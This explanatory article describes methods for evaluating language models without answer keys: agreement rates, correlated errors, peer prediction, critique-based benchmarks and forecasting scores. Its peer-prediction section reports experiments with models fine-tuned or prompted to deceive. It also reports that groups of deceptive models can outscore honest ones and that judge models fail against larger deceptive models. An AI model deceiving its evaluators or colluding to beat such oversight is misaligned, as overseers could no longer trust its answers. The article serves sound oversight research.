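Multiplying the top two products and dividing by the bottom one cancels the edges of B and C, leaving the square of A's edge: 0.48 × 0.36 ÷ 0.24 = 0.72. A's edge is therefore 0.849, and its accuracy is about 0.92. Dividing 0.48 and 0.36 by 0.849 gives edges of 0.566 for B and 0.424 for C, or accuracies of about 0.78 and 0.71.

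Accuracies of 0.08, 0.22 and 0.29 would produce the same agreement rates as 0.92, 0.78 and 0.71, because reversing the sign of every model's edge over chance leaves the product for each pair unchanged. The evaluator therefore has to assume that each model beats chance. This assumption is usually safe, but not for questions selected because models get them wrong.

The estimates also need a lot of questions. With 1,000 questions, an agreement rate near 62% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The estimate of A's accuracy would be 99% if the true agreement rate between B and C were 59% instead of 62%, and 88% if it were 65%.

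Dawid and Skene's full method handles more than two options, any number of observers, and observers who make some mistakes more readily than others. It alternates between two calculations, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) writes out for language models that label data:

1. Start with a guess at how likely each answer to each question is to be true, such as its share of the votes.
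2. Treat those probabilities as correct and work out, for each model, how often it gives each answer when a particular answer is true.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to models that now look more reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

This also produces a best guess at the answers. Suppose A answers yes and B and C answer no. With the accuracies above, and yes and no equally common, yes has about a 58% chance of being correct because A is much more accurate than B and C, although a majority vote would return no.

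### What shared mistakes do to the estimate

Suppose A and B are the same model under two names, C is independent, and all three are 70% accurate. A and B always agree, while C agrees with each of them 58% of the time. The product of the edges is 1 for A and B and 0.16 for each of the other two pairs. The formula therefore estimates the accuracy of A and B at 100%, which is 30 points too high, and that of C at 58%, which is 12 points too low.

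Weaker dependence between models distorts the accuracy estimates less, but it is harder to notice. In every row of this table, each of the three models is right 70% of the time.

| How the errors are related | Agreement rates | Estimated accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 58%, 58%, 58% | 70%, 70%, 70% |
| Independent, but half the questions are easy (90% accuracy) and half are hard (50%) | 66%, 66%, 66% | 78%, 78%, 78% |
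| Every pair of models has an error correlation of 0.39 | 74%, 74%, 74% | 85%, 85%, 85% |
| Two identical models and one independent model | 100%, 58%, 58% | 100%, 100%, 58% |

The result in the second row can occur even if the models share no misconceptions. If some questions are harder than others for every model, errors cluster on the hard ones and the models' estimated accuracy is too high.

*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) states the assumption formally: given the true answer, one predictor's errors don't help predict another's. It suggests that this may nearly hold for advisers who did not communicate, or for algorithms with different designs or independent sources of information. It is less likely to hold for language models, which have similar designs and learn from much of the same text.

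### How far models' errors are correlated

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so raw agreement is a poor measure of shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. On a four-option question, two models choosing at random among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, the average was 60%. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, it was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

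Models from the same company matched more often. More accurate models also matched more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. When both were wrong, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer 99.87% of the time, though they have no publicly stated connection.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure called CAPA, which compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

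CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models are each 80% accurate on four-option questions. If they were independent, both would be right 64% of the time and they would give the same wrong answer 1.3% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3), so they would agree 65.3% of the time. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, CAPA is (0.8 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or 0.42. A CAPA of zero would mean that they agree no more often than independent models would. The full version of CAPA uses the probabilities the models assign to each option instead of only their top choices.

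Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The overlap in models' mistakes, measured by CAPA, rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the rise. This is a problem for the agreement method because the most accurate models, which evaluators most want to assess, are also the ones whose mistakes overlap most.

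*Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) measures agreement on questions that have no true answer. Thirteen models wrote multiple-choice questions about concepts that don't exist, such as which two particles take part in the "Peterson interaction", and marked one option as correct. When other models answered, they chose the marked option 54% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The rate was 86% when the question writer had first made up a paragraph about the concept, which the answering model never saw.

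Part of this comes from clues in the wording, since the marked option was often the longest. When the researchers tried to guess the answers to 340 of the questions, they scored 35% and 55%. That still leaves a gap of 19 to 31 points, which can't reflect factual knowledge because there are no facts behind the questions.

More recent work asks how much a group of models is worth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The measure is the number of effective votes,

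effective votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)φ]

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18. More models hardly help. Doubling the panel to 18 at the same correlation would give 2.35 effective votes, while halving the correlation would give 3.5. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tried 32 models on similar tasks and still found only 1.97 to 2.23.

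The combined vote of Kohli's nine models was correct on 72% of the items, while a simulation of independent voters with the same error rates predicted about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people on sentences that are often ambiguous, so some of these errors are defensible readings. But Kohli also found the equivalent of only about two independent votes on a set of paired responses with definite answers.

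Dawid and Skene's method didn't fix this. It got 70.7% on the same items, slightly worse than a majority vote, and 89.5% on another dataset, where a majority vote got 88.7%. *CARE* (2026) replaces the independence assumption with a model of what the errors have in common, such as a shared bias toward long or formal answers. That should help when the evaluator can guess what causes the shared errors. Kohli doubts it can help much, because the correlations between models from different companies were nearly as high as those between models from the same company.

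Choosing models from different companies does reduce the correlation a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models and give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. When one method was used to read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, the average correlation was 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. For two models that each accept 10% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the shared error, the rate at which both accept the same false claim, from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and halving both error rates would reduce it to 2.0%. The measured shared error was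 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, but the difference was reversed when another method was used to read the verdicts.

Pairwise correlations also don't determine how often a whole group of models fails together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions and every pair has a correlation of zero. All three would be wrong together on 12.5% of questions if they were independent, but the share could also be 25% or zero, depending on how the third model's errors line up with those of the other two. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on competition mathematics. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems, and a few of those might have wrong answer keys.

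Models can also make the same mistakes in specialized subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but counting votes doesn't show which model that is.

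### Ranking models in groups of three

An evaluator who only wants to know which model is better doesn't need to estimate accuracy. *Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Dhurandhar, Nair et al., 2024) presents a ranking method based on the idea that an expert and a knowledgeable person can both spot a novice. Each model in a group of three evaluates the other two, and the method uses these evaluations to identify the worst of the three. Repeating this with different triplets produces a full ranking. In the paper's experiments on summaries, multiple-choice questions and dialogue, the method reliably recovered the true rankings.

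In a simplified version of the method, each of three models compares its yes/no answers with those of the other two and votes against the one it matches less often. Suppose models A, B and C are 90%, 80% and 60% accurate, with independent errors. A matches B 74% of the time and C 58%, so it votes against C. B matches A 74% of the time and C 56%, so it also votes against C. C votes against B, but the two-to-one majority correctly identifies C as the least accurate.

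Suppose B and C are both 60% accurate and make identical mistakes. They match each other every time and match A only 58% of the time, so both vote against A, the best model of the three. More questions would only make the wrong result more certain. Dhurandhar and colleagues give sufficient conditions for their method to succeed, and an evaluator should check that these conditions are plausible for the models being ranked before using the ranking.

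*ReasonerRank* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports better results than triplet ranking. Its method scores each response's explanation and evidence as well as its answer, then refines the ranking using a consensus answer built from the models that look most reliable. But if those models share a mistake, the consensus answer will contain it.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction rewards a model for giving an answer that helps to predict what others say, whereas the methods so far reward it for giving the same answer as they do. Economists developed peer prediction to get honest answers from people when nobody can check the answers, and it is related to the "surprisingly popular" method for human crowds. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied it to language models. Peer prediction works on long written answers, which a majority vote can't handle.

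The method needs several models that answer the question and at least one separate model called the expert. The expert may be much weaker than the others, because it only has to estimate how likely a piece of text is. Scoring goes as follows:

1. Every participating model answers the question.
2. The evaluator picks one model as the source, whose answer is to be scored, and another as the target.
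3. The expert estimates the probability of the target's answer without seeing the source's answer.
4. The expert reads the source's answer and estimates the probability again.
5. The source earns the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.
6. The evaluator repeats this for every combination of source, target and expert, and averages each source's scores.

Suppose the expert gives the target's answer a 20% chance at first and 50% after reading the source's answer. The source earns log 0.5 − log 0.2 = 0.92. If the source's answer had misled the expert into lowering the probability to 10%, the source would have earned −0.69.

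The scores are meant to favour the better-informed model even when it disagrees with the others. Someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but someone who falls for the trick can't predict the right solution. The method depends on the expert making that inference. If two models say that Sydney is the capital of Australia and a third says Canberra, a weak expert may just notice that one "Sydney" makes another more likely.

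#### What the experiments found

Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to give deceptive answers, which made it less accurate, and then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy. The scores came from an expert model with 135 million parameters, and they worked better as a training signal than direct grades from a seven-billion-parameter judge model.

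Qiu and colleagues also told one copy of a model to be honest and another to deceive, then checked which scored higher. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest copy of Qwen2.5-3B scored higher on 80% of questions. Across these experiments, weak experts often did better than strong ones, while judge models did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. The researchers' explanation is that a weak expert can't solve the problem alone, so it relies more on the source's answer, and a misleading answer does more damage to its predictions.

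The results depend a lot on the combination of models. With Qwen2.5-3B as the expert, the honest copy of Qwen2.5-7B won only 44% of the time, which is worse than chance.

Detecting deception is also easier than detecting error. On individual answers, the correlation between peer prediction scores and correctness was 0.19 with a 500-million-parameter expert and −0.16 with a seven-billion-parameter one. For a seven-billion-parameter judge model, it was 0.24. Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low, but that doesn't explain the negative one. When scores were averaged over whole subjects, their correlation with accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

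#### What resistance to deception means here

The claim rests partly on a theorem that assumes all participants and experts share the same prior, meaning the same beliefs about which combinations of answers are likely. Under that assumption, honest answers form an equilibrium, meaning no model can raise its expected score by being the only one to lie. No other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. Qiu and colleagues call the shared prior unrealistic and prove an approximate version of the theorem for large groups whose priors vary within limits and come from the same population.

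"Honest" here means that a model reports what it believes. A model that believes a common myth is therefore honest when it repeats the myth, and if the other models believe it too, its answer may predict theirs very well. The theorem also covers only cases where one model changes its behaviour at a time, so it doesn't rule out a group that lies together. When two or three of the four participants were deceptive and the expert was Mistral-7B, the deceptive models scored higher than the honest ones. Results were better with a smaller expert, but they were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

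An incentive also affects only models that respond to it. Developers did not train the models in ordinary use on peer prediction scores, so the theorem gives no guarantee for those models. The only evidence that the method works on them comes from the experiments, which used 2024 models much weaker than today's best.

### Testing for dependence

With three models, the agreement method uses up all the information it has. Three rates give three accuracies, and nothing is left over to check the assumption. Four models have six agreement rates but only four accuracies, so an evaluator can test whether the rates fit together. Write r₁₂ for 2q − 1 between models 1 and 2, and so on. If the errors are independent, then

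r₁₂ × r₃₄ = r₁₃ × r₂₄ = r₁₄ × r₂₃

because each product contains all four edges once. If models 1 and 2 are copies and all four are 70% accurate, the product on the left is 1 × 0.16 = 0.16 and the others are 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.026, so the test exposes the copies. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, build their estimates on a general form of this pattern.

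The test cannot detect shared errors when every pair of models shares them to the same degree. Four models that are each 70% accurate, with a correlation of 0.39 between each pair's errors, have six identical agreement rates. They pass the test perfectly, but their estimated accuracy is 85%. Gorbett and colleagues prove more generally that, without labels or further assumptions, no statistic can distinguish two models that agree on the truth from two that consistently agree on the same falsehood.

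Some errors that two models share can be detected from contradictions in their answers. Gorbett and colleagues extend the negation check to two models, for example by asking each whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If both models say yes to both questions, they share an error. If this happens on 6 of 100 pairs of questions, the models share errors on at least 6% of the pairs, and possibly many more, because the check can't detect pairs on which both models are wrong but consistent.

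Evaluators can also test models with questions about invented concepts. Agreement about an invented concept such as the Peterson interaction can't come from knowledge, so if a group of models agrees much more often than chance on such questions, the evaluator has good reason to distrust the group's agreement on other questions. Low agreement would be less informative, since the models could still share misconceptions about real things.

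The most direct diagnostic is to run the agreement method on questions with known answers, as similar as possible to the ones without, and compare its estimates with the real accuracies. The evaluator can also use these questions to count how often two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer. Kohli found that the number of effective votes stabilized after about 200 items, and recommends caution when it is less than half the number of models. The panels tested by Kohli and by Li and colleagues all fall far below that threshold.

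An accuracy figure based on agreement is believable only when the models beat chance, the questions have single correct answers, and the models' errors look independent on similar questions with known answers. Without that evidence, it is safer to treat the figure as an upper estimate for the group as a whole, since shared errors usually raise it. Using repeated samples from one model instead of answers from different models makes the figure less reliable. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that when GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to a hard science question in at least 80% of its attempts, that answer was wrong 48% of the time.

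Disagreement puts a lower limit on the models' error rates under much weaker assumptions. If two models give different answers to a question with one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong, however their errors are related. Models A and B in the opening example disagreed on 26% of the questions, so their error rates add up to at least 26%, and at least one model has an error rate of 13% or more.

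## Searching for errors, and waiting for the truth to emerge

When two models give different answers to a question with one correct answer, evidence of a specific mistake can show which of them is wrong. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that four fifth powers of positive whole numbers never add up to another fifth power. A model might write a 50-page proof of this, and an expert might need days to find the faulty step. But one line refutes it:

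27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Anyone with a calculator can confirm that both sides equal 61,917,364,224. The equation is a witness of error, a short piece of evidence that proves an answer wrong and can be checked on its own. Other witnesses include an input that makes a program fail and two sentences in a report that contradict each other. Some witnesses prove less than others. A faulty step shows that a proof fails, though its conclusion may still be true, while the equation above shows that the conclusion itself is false.

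Confirming an error in a long answer takes less checking than confirming that the whole answer is right, because only the witness that proves the error has to be checked. Finding that witness can still be hard. Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a computer search to find a counterexample to Euler's conjecture in 1966, nearly two centuries after Euler proposed it.

### Models that look for errors in each other's answers

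Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, give the search to language models and leave people to check what the models find. They call the method Critique-Resilient Benchmarking. They designed it for a time when people can no longer write hard enough questions or check whole answers. It works as follows:

1. One model, the author, writes a question and answers it.
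2. Every other model looks for errors in that answer and faults in the question. If a single objection holds up, the evaluator drops the question.
3. The other models each answer the surviving question.
4. The author either accepts each answer or alleges a specific error in it.
5. The author and the answerer can debate the allegation, for up to five turns each.
6. The models not involved vote on the allegation. A unanimous vote settles it, and otherwise people decide.

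The answerer wins if the author accepts the answer or the allegation fails. The author wins if the allegation succeeds or the answerer gives up. Step 2 stops authors from winning with impossible questions. An author can also object that an answer is too obscure to check. Without that rule, a model could hide a mistake in a proof by leaving out the steps where someone might find it.

One of their examples concerns an operator, a kind of mathematical transformation, and the numbers called its eigenvalues. The answer defined the "trace norm" as the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. The critic replied that it is the sum of their absolute values. If the eigenvalues are 3 and 4, the first definition gives 5 and the second gives 7. The answerer conceded, but GPT-3.5 still voted for the answerer, even though its own explanation called the critique valid. A split vote like this sends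 the allegation to a person, who only has to rule on that definition.

### Ranking the models

Nobody labels the questions as easy or hard. Marro and colleagues estimate difficulty from the results, using a version of the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rank players from wins and losses:

chance that the answerer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s − d))

Here s is the answerer's strength and d is the question's difficulty, which is the author's usual level plus an adjustment for that question. If s equals d, the answerer has a 50% chance. The chance rises to 73% if s is 1 higher and falls to 27% if s is 1 lower. A computer looks for the strengths and difficulties that best fit all the results, with a penalty for extreme values.

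An author's score depends on both writing hard questions and noticing mistakes in the answers, and the results can't separate these two skills. When an author accepts an answer, the question may have been easy, or the author may have missed an error. Marro and colleagues therefore warn against treating the score as a general measure of ability.

### What the experiment found

The experiment used eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, and 44 areas of mathematics. Each model wrote one question per area, 352 in total. After up to five attempts at each, 271 questions remained. The four strongest models each kept all 44 of their questions, while GPT-3.5 kept only eight. Seven models answered each remaining question, which produced 1,897 contests. Answerers won 1,226 of them and authors won 671.

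The human adjudicators all had a master's degree or a PhD in mathematics or computer science, and they could use any tool, including language models. They worked for about 90 hours. In the main run they ruled on 61 allegations, or 186 including the preliminary experiments. If the 90 hours cover all 186, each ruling took about half an hour on average.

The answerers' scores had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with results on three mathematics competitions. However, on the AIME competition, four of the eight models scored 89% to 96% and the other four scored 6% to 20%. A method that separated these two groups correctly and ordered the models at random within each would have an average correlation of 0.76. The experiment therefore shows that the method can distinguish strong models from weak ones, but gives little evidence that it can rank the strong ones.

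The scores also predicted new results. Marro and colleagues estimated strengths from some of the questions and used them to predict the contests on the rest. They were right 92% of the time, compared with 65% for always predicting the more common result.

They then asked whether weak adjudicators could replace people. People had decided only about 44 of the 1,897 contests, so replacing them could hardly change the ranking of answerers. With any of the eight models as adjudicator, the new ranking had a correlation of at least 0.976 with the original. Verdicts on individual allegations are a more direct test, and there all the models, including GPT-3.5, consistently agreed with the people. That supports the idea that checking a witness takes less skill than answering the question, although the number of allegations was small.

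People also reviewed few of the successful allegations. The panels of models upheld 566 of them unanimously, with no human review. Language models often share mistakes, so an evaluator should have people check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts too.

### What survival proves

When an answer survives, we know only that the critics who examined it did not refute it. Suppose 30 of 100 answers are wrong. If critics find 80% of the errors, they refute 24 answers, and 6 of the 76 survivors (8%) are wrong. If they find only 20%, they refute 6 answers, and 24 of the 94 survivors (26%) are wrong. Weaker critics make the same answers look better because they refute fewer of them.

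Marro and colleagues looked for missed errors by checking whether surviving answers contradicted each other. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, compared 3,779 pairs of answers to the same questions and classified 4.2% as incompatible. For pairs from the four strongest models, the rate was at most 0.4%. At least one answer in each incompatible pair is wrong, but the check can miss a mistake that both answers share.

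They also report that GPT-5.4 agreed with 88% to 96% of the models' critiques, even for models that answered few questions correctly. They conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them. However, the accompanying F1 scores are consistent with a comparison that covered only alleged errors, not answers the critics accepted. If so, the figures show that alleged errors are usually real, but not how many errors the critics missed.

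An evaluator can estimate how many errors critics miss by planting some errors. If the evaluator puts 50 into answers known to be correct and the critics find 40, they have caught 80% of the planted errors. The rate for natural errors may be lower, because a model usually also rates its own mistakes as correct.

The method also needs a field where wrong answers contain errors that a critic can point to. This is mostly true of mathematics and programming, but a poem can be dull without containing an error, and a forecast can be badly judged without contradicting itself. Even in mathematics, a false claim that some object exists may have no short refutation, because refuting it means ruling out every candidate. Marro and colleagues tested the method only on mathematics and leave open whether it could work for ethics, creative writing or policy analysis.

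### Testing models on unanswered questions

Critique-Resilient Benchmarking still relies on questions that a model claims it can answer. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead collects 500 unanswered questions that people posted on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They range from pure mathematics to identifying a half-remembered science fiction book.

They started with about 3 million unanswered questions on 80 sites and filtered them in three stages:

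- Simple rules kept questions that were at least two years old, had plenty of views and votes, and had no answers at all. This left 33,916.
- One language model tried to answer each question, and another judged whether the question was clear, solvable in principle and objective, and how likely the attempt was to be right. This left 7,685.
- Human reviewers chose the final 500, though for many sites they simply took the questions with the most votes.

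A question can pass all three stages because nobody with the right knowledge ever tried it. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that a model with good web search might answer some of these questions quickly. That would still help the person who asked, but it would show less about the model's reasoning.

#### How the validators work

Nie and colleagues have no answer key, so they use language models as "validators" to discard wrong answers before experts review them. Their main validator has three stages. It first infers a question from the answer and compares it with the real one, which catches answers that don't address the question. It then checks for factual and logical errors, and finally judges whether the answer is correct and complete. It repeats each check three times, and an answer must pass every time.

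To find out how well validators work, they needed questions with known answers, so they used 500 from Humanity's Last Exam. The strictest version combined two models and required both to accept an answer. Its accuracy was 85.4%, which sounds good, but only 40% of the answers it accepted were right. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Validator accepted | Validator rejected |
|---|---|---|
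| Right answers | 16 | 49 |
| Wrong answers | 24 | 411 |

A validator that rejected every answer would have been 87% accurate, because 435 of the 500 answers were wrong. The real validator was still useful, because an expert who read only the answers it accepted would find a right one about three times as often as an expert who read them all. However, it also rejected three-quarters of the right answers. Some of its apparent mistakes may be errors in the exam's answer key.

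Nie and colleagues compared six validators and found that they did not rank models reliably. Four different models each came first under at least one validator, so the researchers advise against building a leaderboard from validators alone.

#### How many answers were right

The validator accepted at least one answer to 144 of the 500 questions. By September 22, 2025, people had checked answers to 91 of these and found correct ones for 10, six of them in mathematics. OpenAI's o3-pro had the most accepted answers, 75, and four of the 46 that people checked were correct. Many of the wrong answers cited nonexistent references, which the validator could not detect because it did not search the web.

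The 11% success rate is well below the 31% that the same type of validator, based on OpenAI's o3, achieved on the exam. One likely reason is that fewer of the answers were right to begin with. On the exam, this validator accepted about 34% of right answers and 11% of wrong ones. If 20 of 1,000 answers were right, it would accept about 7 right answers and 111 wrong ones, so only 6% of the accepted answers would be right. A validator tested on easier questions will therefore look more trustworthy than it is on unsolved ones.

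Nie and colleagues add that the checked answers were probably worse than the unchecked ones, because proving an answer wrong is easier than proving it right. The models gave 11 correct answers to those 10 questions, too few to rank eight models. The models are now more than a year old, but the questions are still useful. The project's website accepts answers from newer models and reviews from experts, and the designers can replace solved questions with others from the pool of more than 7,000.

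### Scoring forecasts after the event

Evaluators can measure a forecast's accuracy by waiting for the outcome, though consistency checks can expose some bad forecasts sooner. The forecasting website Metaculus regularly tests major models this way, giving them the same prompt on open questions and scoring their forecasts as the questions resolve (*FutureEval*, 2026). It also holds tournaments for forecasting bots, programs that combine models with tools such as news search.

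Typical questions in the spring 2026 tournament were how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares before March 15. Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of ten bots on 99 questions, after excluding any with problems in how they resolved. It chose the bots by their results on other questions, so that luck on these 99 would not affect the selection. It hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying.

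The comparison uses the logarithm of the probability that each team gave to what actually happened. For a yes/no question,

bots' score = 100 × log(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

Suppose the bots give an event a 60% chance and the professionals give it 66%. If it happens, the bots score 100 × log(0.60 ÷ 0.66), or −9.5. If it doesn't, they score 100 × log(0.40 ÷ 0.34), or +16.3. A single question is weak evidence of which team is more accurate, since the worse forecaster often gets the better score. Over many questions, the more accurate team should get the better score overall.

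The bots' average was −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026) reports an average of −0.26 for the summer season in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. On a yes/no question, a gap of 0.26 points is about the difference between forecasts of 60% and 59.8%. Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935, meaning that two equally good teams would show a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the result depends on which bots are in the team.

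A gap that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that the teams are equal. For the spring result, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals could have been almost 5 points better or the bots more than 2 points better. For the same reason, Metaculus declines to call the result a tie. To narrow the margin of error from 3.6 points to 1, it would need about 13 times as many questions, or roughly 1,300. At 99 questions every four months, that would take more than four years.

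Models change much faster than that. GPT-5.1 scored best in Metaculus's spring comparison, and by December OpenAI's newest model was GPT-6.2. An evaluator can get results sooner by asking about events a few weeks away, but the score then applies mainly to short-term forecasts.

### Which questions get an outcome

Forecasters disagree about how much these short-term results prove. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accurate prediction. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity and argues that short-term questions limit what anyone can conclude. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells forecasts by superforecasters, and it acknowledges that its evidence from client work is a small sample, but its point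 about short-term questions is sound.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now matches or beats the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, and asks how quickly this success fades on unusual ones. One example is how a Democratic win at the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. This effect can't be scored against an outcome, because nobody observes what would have happened under the other election result. Even a forecast of what would follow a Democratic win can be scored only if the Democrats win.

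Scoring questions as soon as they resolve can also reverse a ranking. Imagine 100 questions about whether various events will happen by 2030. In the end 60 of them do, including 20 in the first year. Model A gives every event a 95% chance, and model B gives every event 60%. After one year, only the 20 events that have happened have a settled outcome, since the other 80 could still happen. These are the Brier scores, where lower is better:

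| | After one year (20 events, all yes) | After the deadline (all 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (95%) | 0.003 | 0.363 |
| Model B (60%) | 0.160 | 0.240 |

The overconfident model looks almost perfect at first and ends up worse than a model that always says 50%, which would score 0.25. To avoid misleading early scores, an evaluator should fix the list of questions in advance and leave each one out of the score until its deadline, even if the event happens early.

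Building questions from events that have already happened avoids the wait but brings back the same problem. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turned 4,760 published scientific advances into forecasting questions and tested six models on advances from after each model's training data ended. The best model scored 52.6% on whether an advance would happen, while always answering "no" would have scored 57%.

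The models did badly on this test, but the choice of questions may explain part of it. One question asked whether a study would show by December 2025 that a certain type of drug strengthens morphine's pain relief in mice without worsening its effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered no because such a specific result seemed unlikely to appear by then. That reasoning is sensible for a random hypothesis, but this question was in the set because the study had appeared. The questions whose correct answer was "no" were altered versions of real findings, which a forecaster would find hard to tell apart from the originals.

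Wu and colleagues also found that the models' predicted dates for advances were too late, by 9.5 months on average for GPT-5.4. Even a good forecaster's dates would tend to be late on average, because the set contains only advances published by March 2026. It leaves out those that took longer than expected, which would have offset the ones that came early. Llama 3.3 had the best score for dates but the worst for identifying which technical approach would succeed. Its dates may have been closer simply because it tended to give earlier ones.

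### Open mathematical problems

A proof can settle an open problem in mathematics at any time, but no one knows when that will happen. If the proof is written in a language such as Lean, a computer can check every step, so the evaluator doesn't need an answer key or a panel of experts to read the argument. The evaluator still needs to check that the formal statement of the theorem matches the original problem.

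A small omission can make a statement trivial to prove. The twin prime conjecture holds that for every number n there is a prime p greater than n such that p + 2 is also prime. Without "greater than n", p = 3 works every time. Lean would accept a short proof of this easier version, and someone who checked only that the proof compiled would credit the model with solving a famous problem.

Marro and colleagues raise this concern about statements. They also argue that if an AI-written formal proof is too long to read, people have to trust the AI that wrote it. That objection seems weaker, because people have to trust the proof checker rather than the AI, and they can run the same proof through several checkers. Their remaining objection, that many tasks are hard to express formally, applies to most questions outside mathematics.

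Open problems can also show whether a model can produce new ideas. Epoch AI selects problems for its FrontierMath: Open Problems benchmark partly because they have a reasonable chance of requiring ideas that people would recognize as new (*9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, 2026). A solution then counts as a success, and its method is also worth studying.

Tests of research-level mathematics tend to be small. One of them, First Proof, had ten previously unseen problems. In June 2026 the best model solved six of them, according to *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026), or "six or seven", according to *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026). If these were a random sample of similar problems, six out of ten would be consistent with a true success rate from about 26% to 88%.

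A failure on an unsolved problem is hard to interpret. The model may be too weak, or the conjecture may be false or impossible to prove from the usual axioms. If every model fails, the test can't rank them. A success is much more informative, but the problem is then no longer a reliable test for later models, because their training data may include the proof.

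## Grading by experts, rubrics and judge models

Someone has to read a legal memo to judge whether it is good, because no event or proof will settle the question. The evaluator must therefore decide who grades the memo, what form the grade takes, and what standard the grader applies.

An expert or a judge model can grade answers. The grader can award points for each criterion in a rubric or pick the better of two answers. The grader can also compare an answer with a reference answer that an expert wrote, compare it with a rival answer from another model or person, or judge it by the criteria alone.

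### One answer graded in two forms

Suppose a company is about to be sold, and its lawyer asks two models whether a supplier could cancel its contract because of the sale. An expert has written a rubric, and a grader applies it to both answers:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the clause that lets the supplier cancel | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| States the 30-day notice period | 2 | 2 | 2 |
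| Recommends asking the supplier for consent before the sale | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Opens with a short summary | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cites a clause that does not exist | −2 each | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 9 (90%) | 7 (70%) |

Answer B doesn't mention consent. It points out that the clause covers only a sale of the company's own shares, so the buyer could purchase the company's parent without the supplier's permission. The expert who wrote the rubric hadn't thought of this, so B loses 3 points even though its solution is valid.

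A senior lawyer then compares the two answers directly and prefers B, because asking for consent would invite the supplier to demand better terms. B gets credit for its idea, but the evaluator learns only that B won, not why or by how much.

Changing the third criterion to "recommends a workable way to avoid cancellation" would give B all 10 points. But the grader would then have to know what is workable, so a less expert grader might misapply it.

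### Rubrics and preferences tested on the same work

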